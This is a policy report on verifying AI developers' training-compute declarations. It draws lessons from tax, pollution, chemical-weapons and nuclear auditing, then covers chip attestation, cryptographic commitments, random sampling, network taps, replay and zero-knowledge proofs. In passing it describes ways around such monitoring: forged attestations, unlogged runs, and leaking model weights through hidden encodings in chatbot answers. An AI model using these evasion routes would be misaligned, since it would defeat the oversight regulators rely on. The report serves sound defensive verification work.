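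Megaspeed's defence would rebut the accusation that chips were smuggled to China if inspectors tested the chips and found them all in place. The Supermicro case is a reason to ask whether the inspectors switched any of them on. But counting the chips can't rule out that a Chinese company used them remotely. Such use was often lawful before the US rule of November 2026, so even proof of it would not show that Megaspeed had broken the law.

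### Where the chips were and what they computed

The same gap limits what we can learn from all these cases about training disclosures. Even if every check on Supermicro's buyer had worked, the United States would have known which building the servers were in but not whether they were training a model.

Missing chips still matter to a regulator of training runs. At the assumed price of $400,000 per server, $510 million buys about 10,200 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. One buyer's false paperwork over a few weeks could therefore hide enough hardware for an undeclared run above the EU threshold. The regulator's count of known clusters would then be wrong even if no developer had filed a false report.

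Lying about what chips computed would probably be easier than lying about where they are. The alleged smugglers had to obtain thousands of replica servers, rent space for them and change the stickers by hand in front of a camera, while a developer may only have to edit a file to relabel a training run as a failed experiment.

These cases also come from prosecutors, customs officers and reporters, so they include only schemes that somebody noticed. They can't show how often intermediaries falsify records about AI chips, or how many attempts ordinary compliance checks have stopped.

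## How well does double reporting work in tax, pollution control and arms control?

Researchers and officials in some other fields have measured how often reports are wrong, which we can't learn from the smuggling cases. Economists have studied tax authorities and a pollution regulator that compared two reports of the same fact. The body that polices the ban on chemical weapons counts how often exporting and importing countries' reports disagree.

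### Danish wages and self-employed income

In Denmark, employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest, so the authority has a second figure for most people's income. It has no such figure for much of what self-employed people earn. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) compared evasion on the two kinds of income, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves.

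The auditors found that people had left out about 0.3% of the income that someone else also reported, and about 42% of the income that only they were responsible for reporting. The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year, but had no effect on income that someone else also reported, where there was almost nothing to correct.

The gap between 0.3% and 42% doesn't isolate the effect of a second report. The authority audited people at random, but they chose their own jobs, and someone who wants to hide income may prefer to be self-employed. Audits also miss some evasion. If an employer and a worker agree to leave part of a wage off the books, their reports match and an auditor may find nothing wrong. The 0.3% is therefore stronger evidence that workers rarely contradict their employers than that workers and employers rarely cheat together.

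Chip-hours rented from a cloud company resemble wages, because one party pays another for them and both record the price. An employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, so it has a reason not to understate them, and a developer deducts its cloud bill in the same way. In the hypothetical case of the 8,000 chips, the developer declared 10.8 million chip-hours. If it had also deducted a cloud bill of €28.8 million, at €2 an hour, its tax return would have implied 14.4 million chip-hours. The regulator would need access to the accounts, and bulk discounts would make the estimate less precise. A developer that owns its data centre pays no hourly price, so this check would not work on Google or Meta.

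Danish employers are also harder to persuade to file false reports. A company with 1,000 workers that understated everyone's wages would need all 1,000 to keep quiet, while a developer might need the help of only one cloud company. And only the developer reports some of the inputs to a compute figure, such as the number of training tokens and the purpose of each job, so for those inputs it is in the same position as a self-employed taxpayer.

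### Ecuador: more revenue, more costs

Companies pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. Ecuador's tax authority could check much of the revenue, because companies had to list how much they bought from each supplier in order to deduct those purchases. The authority added up these reported purchases, card payments, exports and bank interest to get a minimum figure for each company's revenue. Its information on costs was less complete.

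Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied the authority's first large-scale use of this information. In 24% of all company returns, declared revenue was lower than the total reported by other sources. In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 companies with such gaps and asked them to amend their returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010. The emails about 2008 mentioned a gap without giving its size. Those about 2009 and 2010 included the authority's figure.

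| | Not told the figure (2008 returns) | Told the figure (2009 and 2010 returns) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that amended their return | 19% | 11% and 16% |
| Amending companies that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 39% and 35% |
| Revenue added per dollar of gap, among companies that raised it | 36 cents | 93 cents |

Most companies did nothing. At least 7% of the later emails bounced, and others probably went unread. The authority also had little power to enforce its request, because Ecuadorian law allowed it to prosecute a company for ignoring the request only after delivering a written notice by hand, which it could not afford to do for thousands of companies.

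The companies that did raise their revenue also raised their costs, by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. As a result, their taxable profit rose by less than 4 cents for each dollar of gap the authority had found. Companies had to give 15% of profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the authority gained less than one cent per dollar of gap. Companies most often changed the cost line "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult to verify.

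Some of these costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues argue that a company trying to avoid an audit may understate both revenue and costs, so that it looks small while its profit rate looks normal. In 26% of all returns, the company declared lower costs than other parties had reported. But honest carelessness is a poor explanation for the amended returns as a group. Of the companies that received an email, 28% had originally declared no revenue. Transactions that a company had simply forgotten should also have been about as profitable as the ones it declared, but Carrillo and colleagues found no such relationship. To establish which costs were false, the authority would have had to audit each company in person, and the comparison was supposed to avoid that expense.

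Carrillo and colleagues compared each company's return before and after the email, without a randomly chosen control group. This is reasonable because companies that received no email almost never amended old returns. The results apply to companies with gaps large enough for the authority to pursue, in a country where it had trouble enforcing its requests.

A compute declaration has the same weakness, because a cloud company can't confirm the hours a developer subtracts as excluded work. A developer that learns of a 3.6-million-hour gap can accept the cloud company's figure and call the extra hours failed experiments, much as the companies in Ecuador offset their extra revenue with administrative costs.

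The itemised accounts that Casper and colleagues want would make this harder, provided the developer had to file them before anyone questioned the total. The regulator could also withhold the cloud company's figure at first. The Ecuadorian companies that did not know the size of the gap closed only about a third of it, so the tax authority could see that their amended returns were still too low. An honest developer may need the figure to find a billing error, but the regulator can supply it after the developer answers.

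An AI regulator has a large advantage over Ecuador's tax authority because it deals with tens of models instead of thousands of companies. It could examine the excluded hours whenever the figures disagree. However, Ecuador's figures came from many separate customers, while a developer may have only one cloud supplier.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the readings were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so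 some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The state already required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off firms that filed false reports. Rotating auditors, which might also seem a natural remedy for AI, had not been enough.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a trial covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random, while the other 240 kept the old system. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-test 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second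 year, the fund paid the more accurate auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the technicians also re-tested a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might do so. The readings from both groups of auditors could then be compared with an independent measurement.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, centrally paid and re-checked |
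|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Technicians' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, while the technicians found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The technicians' readings didn't cluster there, which showed that the auditors had made numbers up. Without the technicians' readings, the clustering could have meant that plants were spending just enough on filters to comply.

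The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where they were assigned and re-checked, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. About one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity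 supply as a penalty in the year before the study.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction.

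An AI regulator could copy Gujarat's random assignment of auditors and its central fund, but it might have few auditors to assign. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only two or three firms were qualified, random assignment would do less to stop developers and auditors from building a relationship.

Re-checking is harder to copy for AI training. A technician can take another sample from a factory's chimney ten days after the auditor leaves, because it is still smoking, but nobody can measure a finished training run again without repeating it. The second measurement would have to take place during the run, on a day the developer couldn't predict, or use records made at the time.

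Looking for figures clustered just under the threshold would also be difficult, because developers don't notify the Commission of runs below it. The AI Office would have to request those figures, then obtain a second measurement to distinguish false totals from runs that developers had deliberately kept small.

### Chemical shipments with two declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows trade in many chemicals that have both industrial and military uses, but its members must declare each year how much they import from and export to each country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, compares the importer's figures with the exporter's. Heim and colleagues want a similar design for compute, in which the seller and the buyer both report each transaction.

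Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the figures from exporting and importing countries usually disagree. For 2019, countries declared 817 transfers above the treaty's reporting thresholds, and 581 of them (71%) had discrepancies, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). These involved 92 countries, and earlier years had similar rates. The OPCW counts a discrepancy only when the difference exceeds the threshold for that chemical, which is 30 tonnes for the least restricted group and between one kilogram and one tonne for the others.

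Most of the known causes of discrepancies are innocent. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent. Some officials write tonnes when they mean kilograms, and "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in countries that use a comma as the decimal point. Many of the known causes have an equivalent in compute reporting.

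| Cause | Example from chemical trade | Possible equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Different units | One country gives litres, the other kilograms | One party counts chip-hours, the other counts hours for servers with eight chips |
| Reporting periods | A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | A training run continues into the next quarter |
| Wrong item | An exporter records one chemical as another | A cloud company records H100 hours as H200 hours |
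| Different minimums | One country counts mixtures above 10% strength, the other only those above 30% | A cloud company leaves out small jobs that the developer includes |
| Middlemen | An exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | A developer rents chips through a reseller |

One mistake can also create several discrepancies. A shipment sent in one year and received in the next is missing from the recipient's figures for the first year and the sender's for the second, so the two countries' figures don't match in either year.

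Differences in national rules are harder to fix. The OPCW reviewed the discrepancies for 2015 and found that the most common causes were differences in how countries applied the treaty's decisions and collected their data (*Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration*, 2017). Some countries, for example, apply the minimum weight to each trading company instead of to the national total, so several companies can each stay under it while the country as a whole exceeds it. In November 2024, national officials were still discussing how best to resolve the discrepancies (OPCW, 2025).

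These explanations come from the countries themselves, so they may understate deliberate misreporting. A country can also reply that it has checked its data and found no error, which leaves the difference unexplained. With 581 discrepancies in a year, a diversion of chemicals could easily look like another clerical error.

For compute, this suggests that the 10% false-alarm rate in the earlier example of 100 pairs of reports may be far too low. If the comparison flagged 71% of honest pairs, the regulator would open about 71 investigations a year, about 67 of them into honest developers. Shared definitions would help more than additional reporters. The regulator could require both parties to count chip-hours, use the same dates and include every job, however small. It could agree the format directly with each of the handful of cloud companies, which the OPCW can't do as easily with its members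 and the thousands of traders behind them.

Shared ownership can undermine double reporting for both chemical trade and AI compute. The OPCW's survey asked whether national authorities get their trade data from companies, customs officials, end users or licences. If two countries both rely on companies, and a multinational ships a chemical between its factories in those countries, its head office can supply both figures, which will then match even if they are false. A developer that owns its data centres can likewise supply both the developer's and the data centres' figures.

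The OPCW had no trading partner's report to compare with Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. Its staff spent more than 11 years trying to clarify gaps and inconsistencies, and consistently found that the original declaration was neither accurate nor complete, according to the OPCW (2026). They identified 26 issues, of which only seven had been resolved by April 2026. The OPCW (2026) says that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. Its staff have visited 20 since March 2025, a few months after the fall of the government that made the declaration. Staff could tell from careful reading that the declaration was wrong, but they needed access to the sites to work out what was missing.

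### Measuring nuclear material again

Nuclear inspectors assume from the start that an operator's accounts may be false. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian plants to weapons. Each plant keeps an account of its nuclear material, much as a shop keeps track of stock:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − other recorded losses

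A plant that begins the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 990 should have 130 kilograms left. If the operator measures only 126, the missing 4 kilograms are called "material unaccounted for". They may be stuck in pipes, or they may never have existed, since every measurement has some error. If the combined error is typically 5 kilograms, a 4-kilogram difference is unremarkable. Even a difference of 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough plutonium for a bomb, could be due to measurement error.

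When material moves between plants, the sender and the receiver both measure it, so the inspectors can compare two figures for each shipment. But an operator that has removed 8 kilograms can still balance its own account by recording a closing stock of 130 kilograms when only 122 remain. To catch this, the inspectors have to take their own measurements. They count containers, weigh some, measure the radiation they give off and send samples to a laboratory. They compare the results with the operator's figures for the same containers.

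Suppose the 130 kilograms are supposed to be in 65 containers of 2 kilograms each, and the operator has emptied four. An inspector who measures 20 containers at random has a 78% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. The operator could instead take about 6% from every container. A quick measurement might miss such a small change, but precise weighing and laboratory tests on a few containers could reveal it. Inspectors therefore combine many rough measurements with a few precise ones. They also use seals and cameras so they don't have to remeasure everything on each visit.

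Compute accounting uses the first part of this method but counts chip-hours instead of kilograms. A regulator can also check a random sample of jobs in detail, which works best against a developer that has hidden one large run among many small ones. A developer that understates its utilisation by 6% on every job is much harder to catch, because honest estimates of training compute differ by far more than that.

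The larger difference is that an inspector can measure plutonium again, while a regulator can recount the chips but not the operations they performed last month. The remaining evidence of those operations is the finished model and any records the developer and its suppliers kept.

Material accounts also cover only the material that a country has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that the agency now routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what countries tell it and to plan inspections. They propose similar surveillance to find undeclared data centres, along with customs records, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, but note that a country could put a data centre underground or inside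 a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out.

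## Can hardware and cryptography protect a report from alteration?

A regulator checking a finished training run has to rely on records made during the run, most of which are written by the developer's own software. Cryptography can make later changes to these records detectable. It is harder to determine whether a record was true when it was written, or to find work that nobody recorded.

The developer in an earlier example trained a 200-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens and reported only 8 trillion. Suppose it processed 12 million tokens in each training step, after which it adjusted the parameters once. The run then took a million steps of 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP each. After each step, the training software recorded the time, the number of tokens, and the state of the model before and after. The record of step 500,000 could reach a regulator like this:

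| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| On the chip | The hardware signs a statement about the software it is running |
| Beside the chip | Network taps and power sensors measure the same work separately |
| Minutes later | The developer sends the regulator a fingerprint of the record |
| After the run | The regulator draws records at random, including this one |
| In a sealed room | Another computer repeats the step, or the developer supplies a mathematical proof of it |
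| At the regulator | The regulator learns whether the record was true, without seeing the model or the data |

Parts of this route exist, but nobody has built all of it.

### What a chip can sign

An attestation is a statement about a machine's state or activity, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer puts in the machine's chip. The manufacturer also vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. To request an attestation, the regulator sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of its internal software and settings and signs it together with the random number. The operator can't reuse an earlier statement, because it would contain the wrong number.

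*AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report on verifying AI systems, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already on sale offer "confidential computing", which shields a program and its data from the machine's owner. Anthropic has described how it could use such features to show that only servers proven trustworthy can read sensitive data. Nvidia's H100 chip can also produce attestations, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool doesn't check them on that generation of chips.

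These attestations identify a chip and the software it started with, but they don't count tokens or FLOP. To get a signed record of step 500,000, the regulator would have to approve a logging program, and the hardware would have to attest that this exact program wrote the record. The program would also need reliable information about the training job, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They say that even with verified system software, it is hard to establish what code a chip is running and where the model and data are if the operator tries to disguise them.

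Physical access is another weakness. According to noze, the declared protections of the H100's attestation do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, and a developer that owns its data centre can spend months alone with the chips. Researchers have already forged attestations on commercial hardware. A forged attestation carries a valid signature, so the regulator can't tell it from a real one, and a flaw in one vendor's design could affect every chip of that type. Buying more signed reports from the same vendor would not help, because they could all fail for the same reason.

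In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya therefore advises against relying on any single chain of trust. The paper considers agreements between rival states, which are unlikely to believe that a commercial vendor can resist foreign governments or its own. Inspecting the chips would not rule out tampering, because researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

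### Fixing the record in time

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a record, which the developer publishes so that nobody can later change the record unnoticed. A mathematical function turns a record of any length into the fingerprint, a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. If someone changes the record's token count from 12,000,000 to 8,000,000, the function gives a completely different string. Nobody can practically construct a second record with the same fingerprint.

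The regulator can hold a record's fingerprint without learning the record's contents. It might still guess them by computing fingerprints for every plausible number of tokens until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing its fingerprint.

A million steps would produce a million fingerprints, but the developer can file just one. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats until one is left, which takes 20 rounds for a million records. If the regulator later asks for step 500,000, the developer supplies that step's record and 20 other fingerprints, which total 640 bytes. The regulator can then recompute the last fingerprint and check that it matches the one filed.

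A commitment from the source solves the problem of the dishonest intermediary. In the earlier example of ten certifiers in a row, the reader had only a 60% chance of receiving the original figure. With a commitment, the number of certifiers no longer matters, because the regulator can compare whatever reaches it with the original fingerprint. A vice-president who lowers the total can't produce records that match that fingerprint.

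A fingerprint does much less to protect against a dishonest source, because the fingerprint of a false record will always match that record. But it does make the developer settle on its account early. If the developer commits, during the run, to a description of every job, it can't relabel 3.6 million chip-hours as a failed experiment after seeing the cloud company's bill.

### Drawing records at random

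The regulator can't check a million steps, so it draws a sample after the developer has committed to all of them. If a fraction p of the records are false and the regulator checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the records are false, each draw has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 draws all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the regulator finds at least one false record about 95% of the time. Cankaya gives the results for several sample sizes:

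| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 300 works as well for 100 million records as for 100,000, so the amount of checking doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre.

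Sampling is even better at catching the lie that would matter most under the EU's rule, which is falsely reporting that a run is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. To bring a run of 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP under it, the developer has to hide at least 31% of the work. If every step is the same size, at least 31% of the records must be false, and ten random draws have about a 97% chance of including one. A run only slightly over the threshold is harder to catch, because the developer needs to falsify very few records.

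These figures assume that a check exposes every false record it examines. If it exposes only half of them, 300 draws catch falsification of 1% of records about 78% of the time. The developer must also be unable to predict the draws. The regulator must treat a missing record as a failed check, because otherwise the developer could discard any records it wanted to hide.

### Work that nobody recorded

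Randomly sampling records cannot detect activity that the developer never recorded. If the developer logs one training run honestly and switches logging off for another, every record the regulator draws will be true, however many it draws. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking the declared uses of AI chips and establishing that there are no undeclared uses as separate tasks.

The records can expose missing steps within a declared run. The model's state after each step should match its state before the next. The first record should start from random parameters, and the last should end with the model that the developer sells. A developer that left out 333,000 steps could not link the first record to the last. But a separate, undeclared run leaves no gap in these records, so the regulator needs evidence from outside them.

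Power sensors could provide some. The developer in the earlier example reported 8 trillion tokens and a utilisation of 27%, which together accounted for its 10.1 million chip-hours. Suppose the regulator reruns a small part of the job and finds that the software reaches 40% on the same chips. The declared work should then have taken about 6.7 million chip-hours, leaving 3.4 million unexplained. If power readings show that the chips were busy throughout, the developer may have used the extra time for something else, but slow storage or frequent faults could also explain the gap. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best achievable utilisation and its power use as unsolved research problems.

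The regulator could also check the machines' memory. Cankaya describes a test in which the verifier fills all spare memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it and times the replies. A machine that had kept a hidden model in that space would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere and would reply late. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and filling their drives takes hours, so a regulator could not do this often without disrupting the developer's work.

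### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every connection between a cluster and the outside world. Their design, published by an AI governance group at Oxford, would compute fingerprints of all the traffic and send only those to the verifier. The verifier could later choose some fingerprints and require the operator to send the underlying data to a secure facility for checking.

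A tap alone would leave the operator many ways to smuggle out results. Network packets contain some numbers that computers normally choose at random, and the operator could instead choose them to encode a message. The proposed gateway overwrites these numbers. If either side alone supplied the replacements, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a random number, then reveals it, and the gateway uses a combination of the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.

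The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. The verifier's own device computes the fingerprints, and the operator's own device controls when they leave the building. Each side can watch the other's output through a passive optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that sends a copy of the light down a second path. Both sides have to trust the splitters, which contain no software and are easy to inspect. Both also have to trust the people guarding the building, because a hidden cable or radio link would bypass the gateway.

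The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. A chatbot's answers can vary slightly for innocent reasons, and the operator could use that variation to encode about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity could leak about 40 million bits per second this way. At that rate, the operator could extract the 400-gigabyte model in our example in about 22 hours. An operator that encoded messages in faked hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

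The gateway is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of it in software. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The gateway would make it harder to get the results of hidden training out of the cluster, but would not stop the training itself. It is also better suited to clusters that answer customers' requests than to those that train models. According to Cankaya's system overview, a single set of taps for a training run might have to enclose the entire cluster because the chips exchange so much data. Taps on the connections between chips could monitor the training directly, but would have to handle far more traffic.

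### Running a step again

Once the regulator has drawn step 500,000, it can check the record by repeating the step. The developer loads the saved model, the training text and the settings onto a computer in a sealed room. The computer runs the step and compares the fingerprint of the resulting model with the one in the record. If the developer trained on 12 million tokens but recorded 8 million, repeating the step with 8 million will produce a different model.

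The developer can't save the model after every step, because each copy takes too much space. Training software typically keeps about 14 bytes for each parameter, including running averages that it needs to continue, so one copy of a 200-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8 terabytes. Saving a copy every 1,000 steps would take 2.8 petabytes, which is manageable for a company with thousands of AI chips. The regulator would then have to repeat the training in segments of 1,000 steps, each taking about four days on 100 H100s at 40% utilisation.

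Checking ten segments would add about 1% to the run's compute and would probably catch a developer that had hidden 31% of it. Checking 300 would add 30%, which few developers would accept. Saving ten times as many copies would cut the added compute to 3%, but would require 28 petabytes of storage.

The main objection to replay is that AI chips don't always give the same answer twice. They round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A real chip keeps more digits but performs trillions of additions, often in an order that depends on how the software divided the work.

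Rounding differences compound during training because each step starts from the result of the last, so two honest runs can end up with visibly different parameters. The regulator could accept approximate matches, but the developer could then hide small changes within the tolerance and blame any mismatch on rounding. The difference between 8 million and 12 million tokens should still be obvious after one step, but a subtler change might not be.

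Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this apparent randomness comes from conditions that nobody recorded. Cankaya repeated calculations on rented Nvidia chips using unmodified software for inference (running trained models). When the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same, every bit of the output matched, even on different cards from different cloud companies. The number of requests that a chip processed together also affected the result, but their content did not. An operator could therefore make its work repeatable by also logging this one number for each pass through the model.

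Some models with compressed, whole-number parameters were exceptions. In one, Cankaya traced the varying results to software that let parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finished, which changes from run to run. The same model gave identical results each time with a different software component.

The study also found that the regulator doesn't need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips, including the H100. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Rounding errors depend on the chip and software that produced them, so if a developer misreported either, the regulator's results would probably not match the developer's.

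This is a strong answer for inference, but Cankaya did not test training. The backward pass often uses software that adds results in an unpredictable order. Software with a fixed order also exists and makes training easier to reproduce. Cankaya cites a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that leading developers already prefer it for that reason. If that is right, a regulator could require it without much resistance. Someone would still have to show that an outsider can exactly repeat part of a large training run on different machines.

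Estimates of the performance loss also differ. One earlier method made results independent of how many requests the chip handled together, but reduced the chip's output by about 20%. DeepSeek reports doing the same with minimal loss. Cankaya's approach avoids the question by recording how many requests were handled together instead of changing the software.

### Proving a step without revealing it

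Replay requires the developer to let a computer it may not fully control use its model and data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a file that lets the regulator check that a calculation gave a certain result without seeing the secret inputs. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. The developer first commits to the model's parameters, then attaches a proof to each answer. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

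Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 could prove about 110 tokens per second. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time overall as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the model took 39 minutes, and one commitment was enough for about 16 million requests.

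FlashProve is still much faster than its predecessors. The earlier system VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds. But it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It also proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and never picks words at random, so an ordinary answer from the same model could differ from the one in the proof. The model's design has to be public, although its parameters stay secret.

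The regulator has to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic wrote a formal, machine-checked proof that the method is sound, but according to Help Net Security, the company does not promise that its paper, the formal version and the running code match. The developer has to trust that the proofs leak nothing, but Infobae reports that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the model's parameters.

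FlashProve could close a gap that a training log leaves, although it doesn't prove how much compute went into training. A developer might give the regulator a complete and honest log of an 8 × 10^24 FLOP run, then sell a different model that took twice as much compute. Requiring the developer to prove that its public chatbot uses the final model in the log would prevent this substitution. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a similar use, in which an auditor checks that the model running today is the one that outside experts tested.

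Proving training itself is much further off. If proving cost 72 to 94 times as much as training, the ratio FlashProve has for inference, nobody would prove a whole run. But proving 300 randomly chosen steps out of a million would add 2% to 3% to the cost of training. Cankaya's system overview makes the same argument for inference, using an older proof system for a 13-billion-parameter model. With 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000, the operator could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were reported falsely.

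The 2% to 3% is only an illustration. A proof of training would also have to cover the backward pass and the changes to the parameters, for 12 million tokens at once. It would have to handle rounding too, because proof systems work with whole numbers and training does not. Cankaya calls reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof an open problem, even for inference.

### Who has to trust which part?

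The MIRI system overview combines most of these techniques into one design. Taps send fingerprints to the verifier, which later selects a sample of them. The operator then sends the data matching that sample into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three computers from separate suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each computer checks the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.

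Repeating AI work takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya proposes giving each party a small, simple device that manages a fast but untrusted machine. The device sends the machine the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so even a compromised machine can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation.

The operator and the verifier each trust their own simple device, and jointly inspect only the optical splitters, one-way cables and enclosures. Both parties still depend on guards, cameras and searches to prevent tampering. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

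This is more than a domestic regulator would need to check a compute figure. Cankaya assumes two rival states with the best hackers in the world, and doubts that checking total FLOP alone would reveal secret AI development. The design therefore tries to identify every pass through a model. A regulator with the power to enter a building and fine the company could probably rely on commitments and occasional replay on machines it controls.

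The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose spread the trust among different people and equipment:

| Layer | Evidence | What the regulator has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of each chip's activity | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
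| Power and other sensors | Physical readings, checked against repeated work | The sensors and a secure cluster for analysis | Nobody can yet reliably infer the work from the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | That someone who knows will speak up | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | The interviewers' ability to spot lies | Accomplices may lie well |
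| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | The intelligence agency | Other countries can't easily check its findings |

The hardware layers could be less independent than this suggests. Taps and sensors both need a secure cluster to analyse their data. If a regulator built one cluster for both to save money, a single flaw in it could let the same false record pass both layers. Using chips from one manufacturer in all three layers would create a similar risk.

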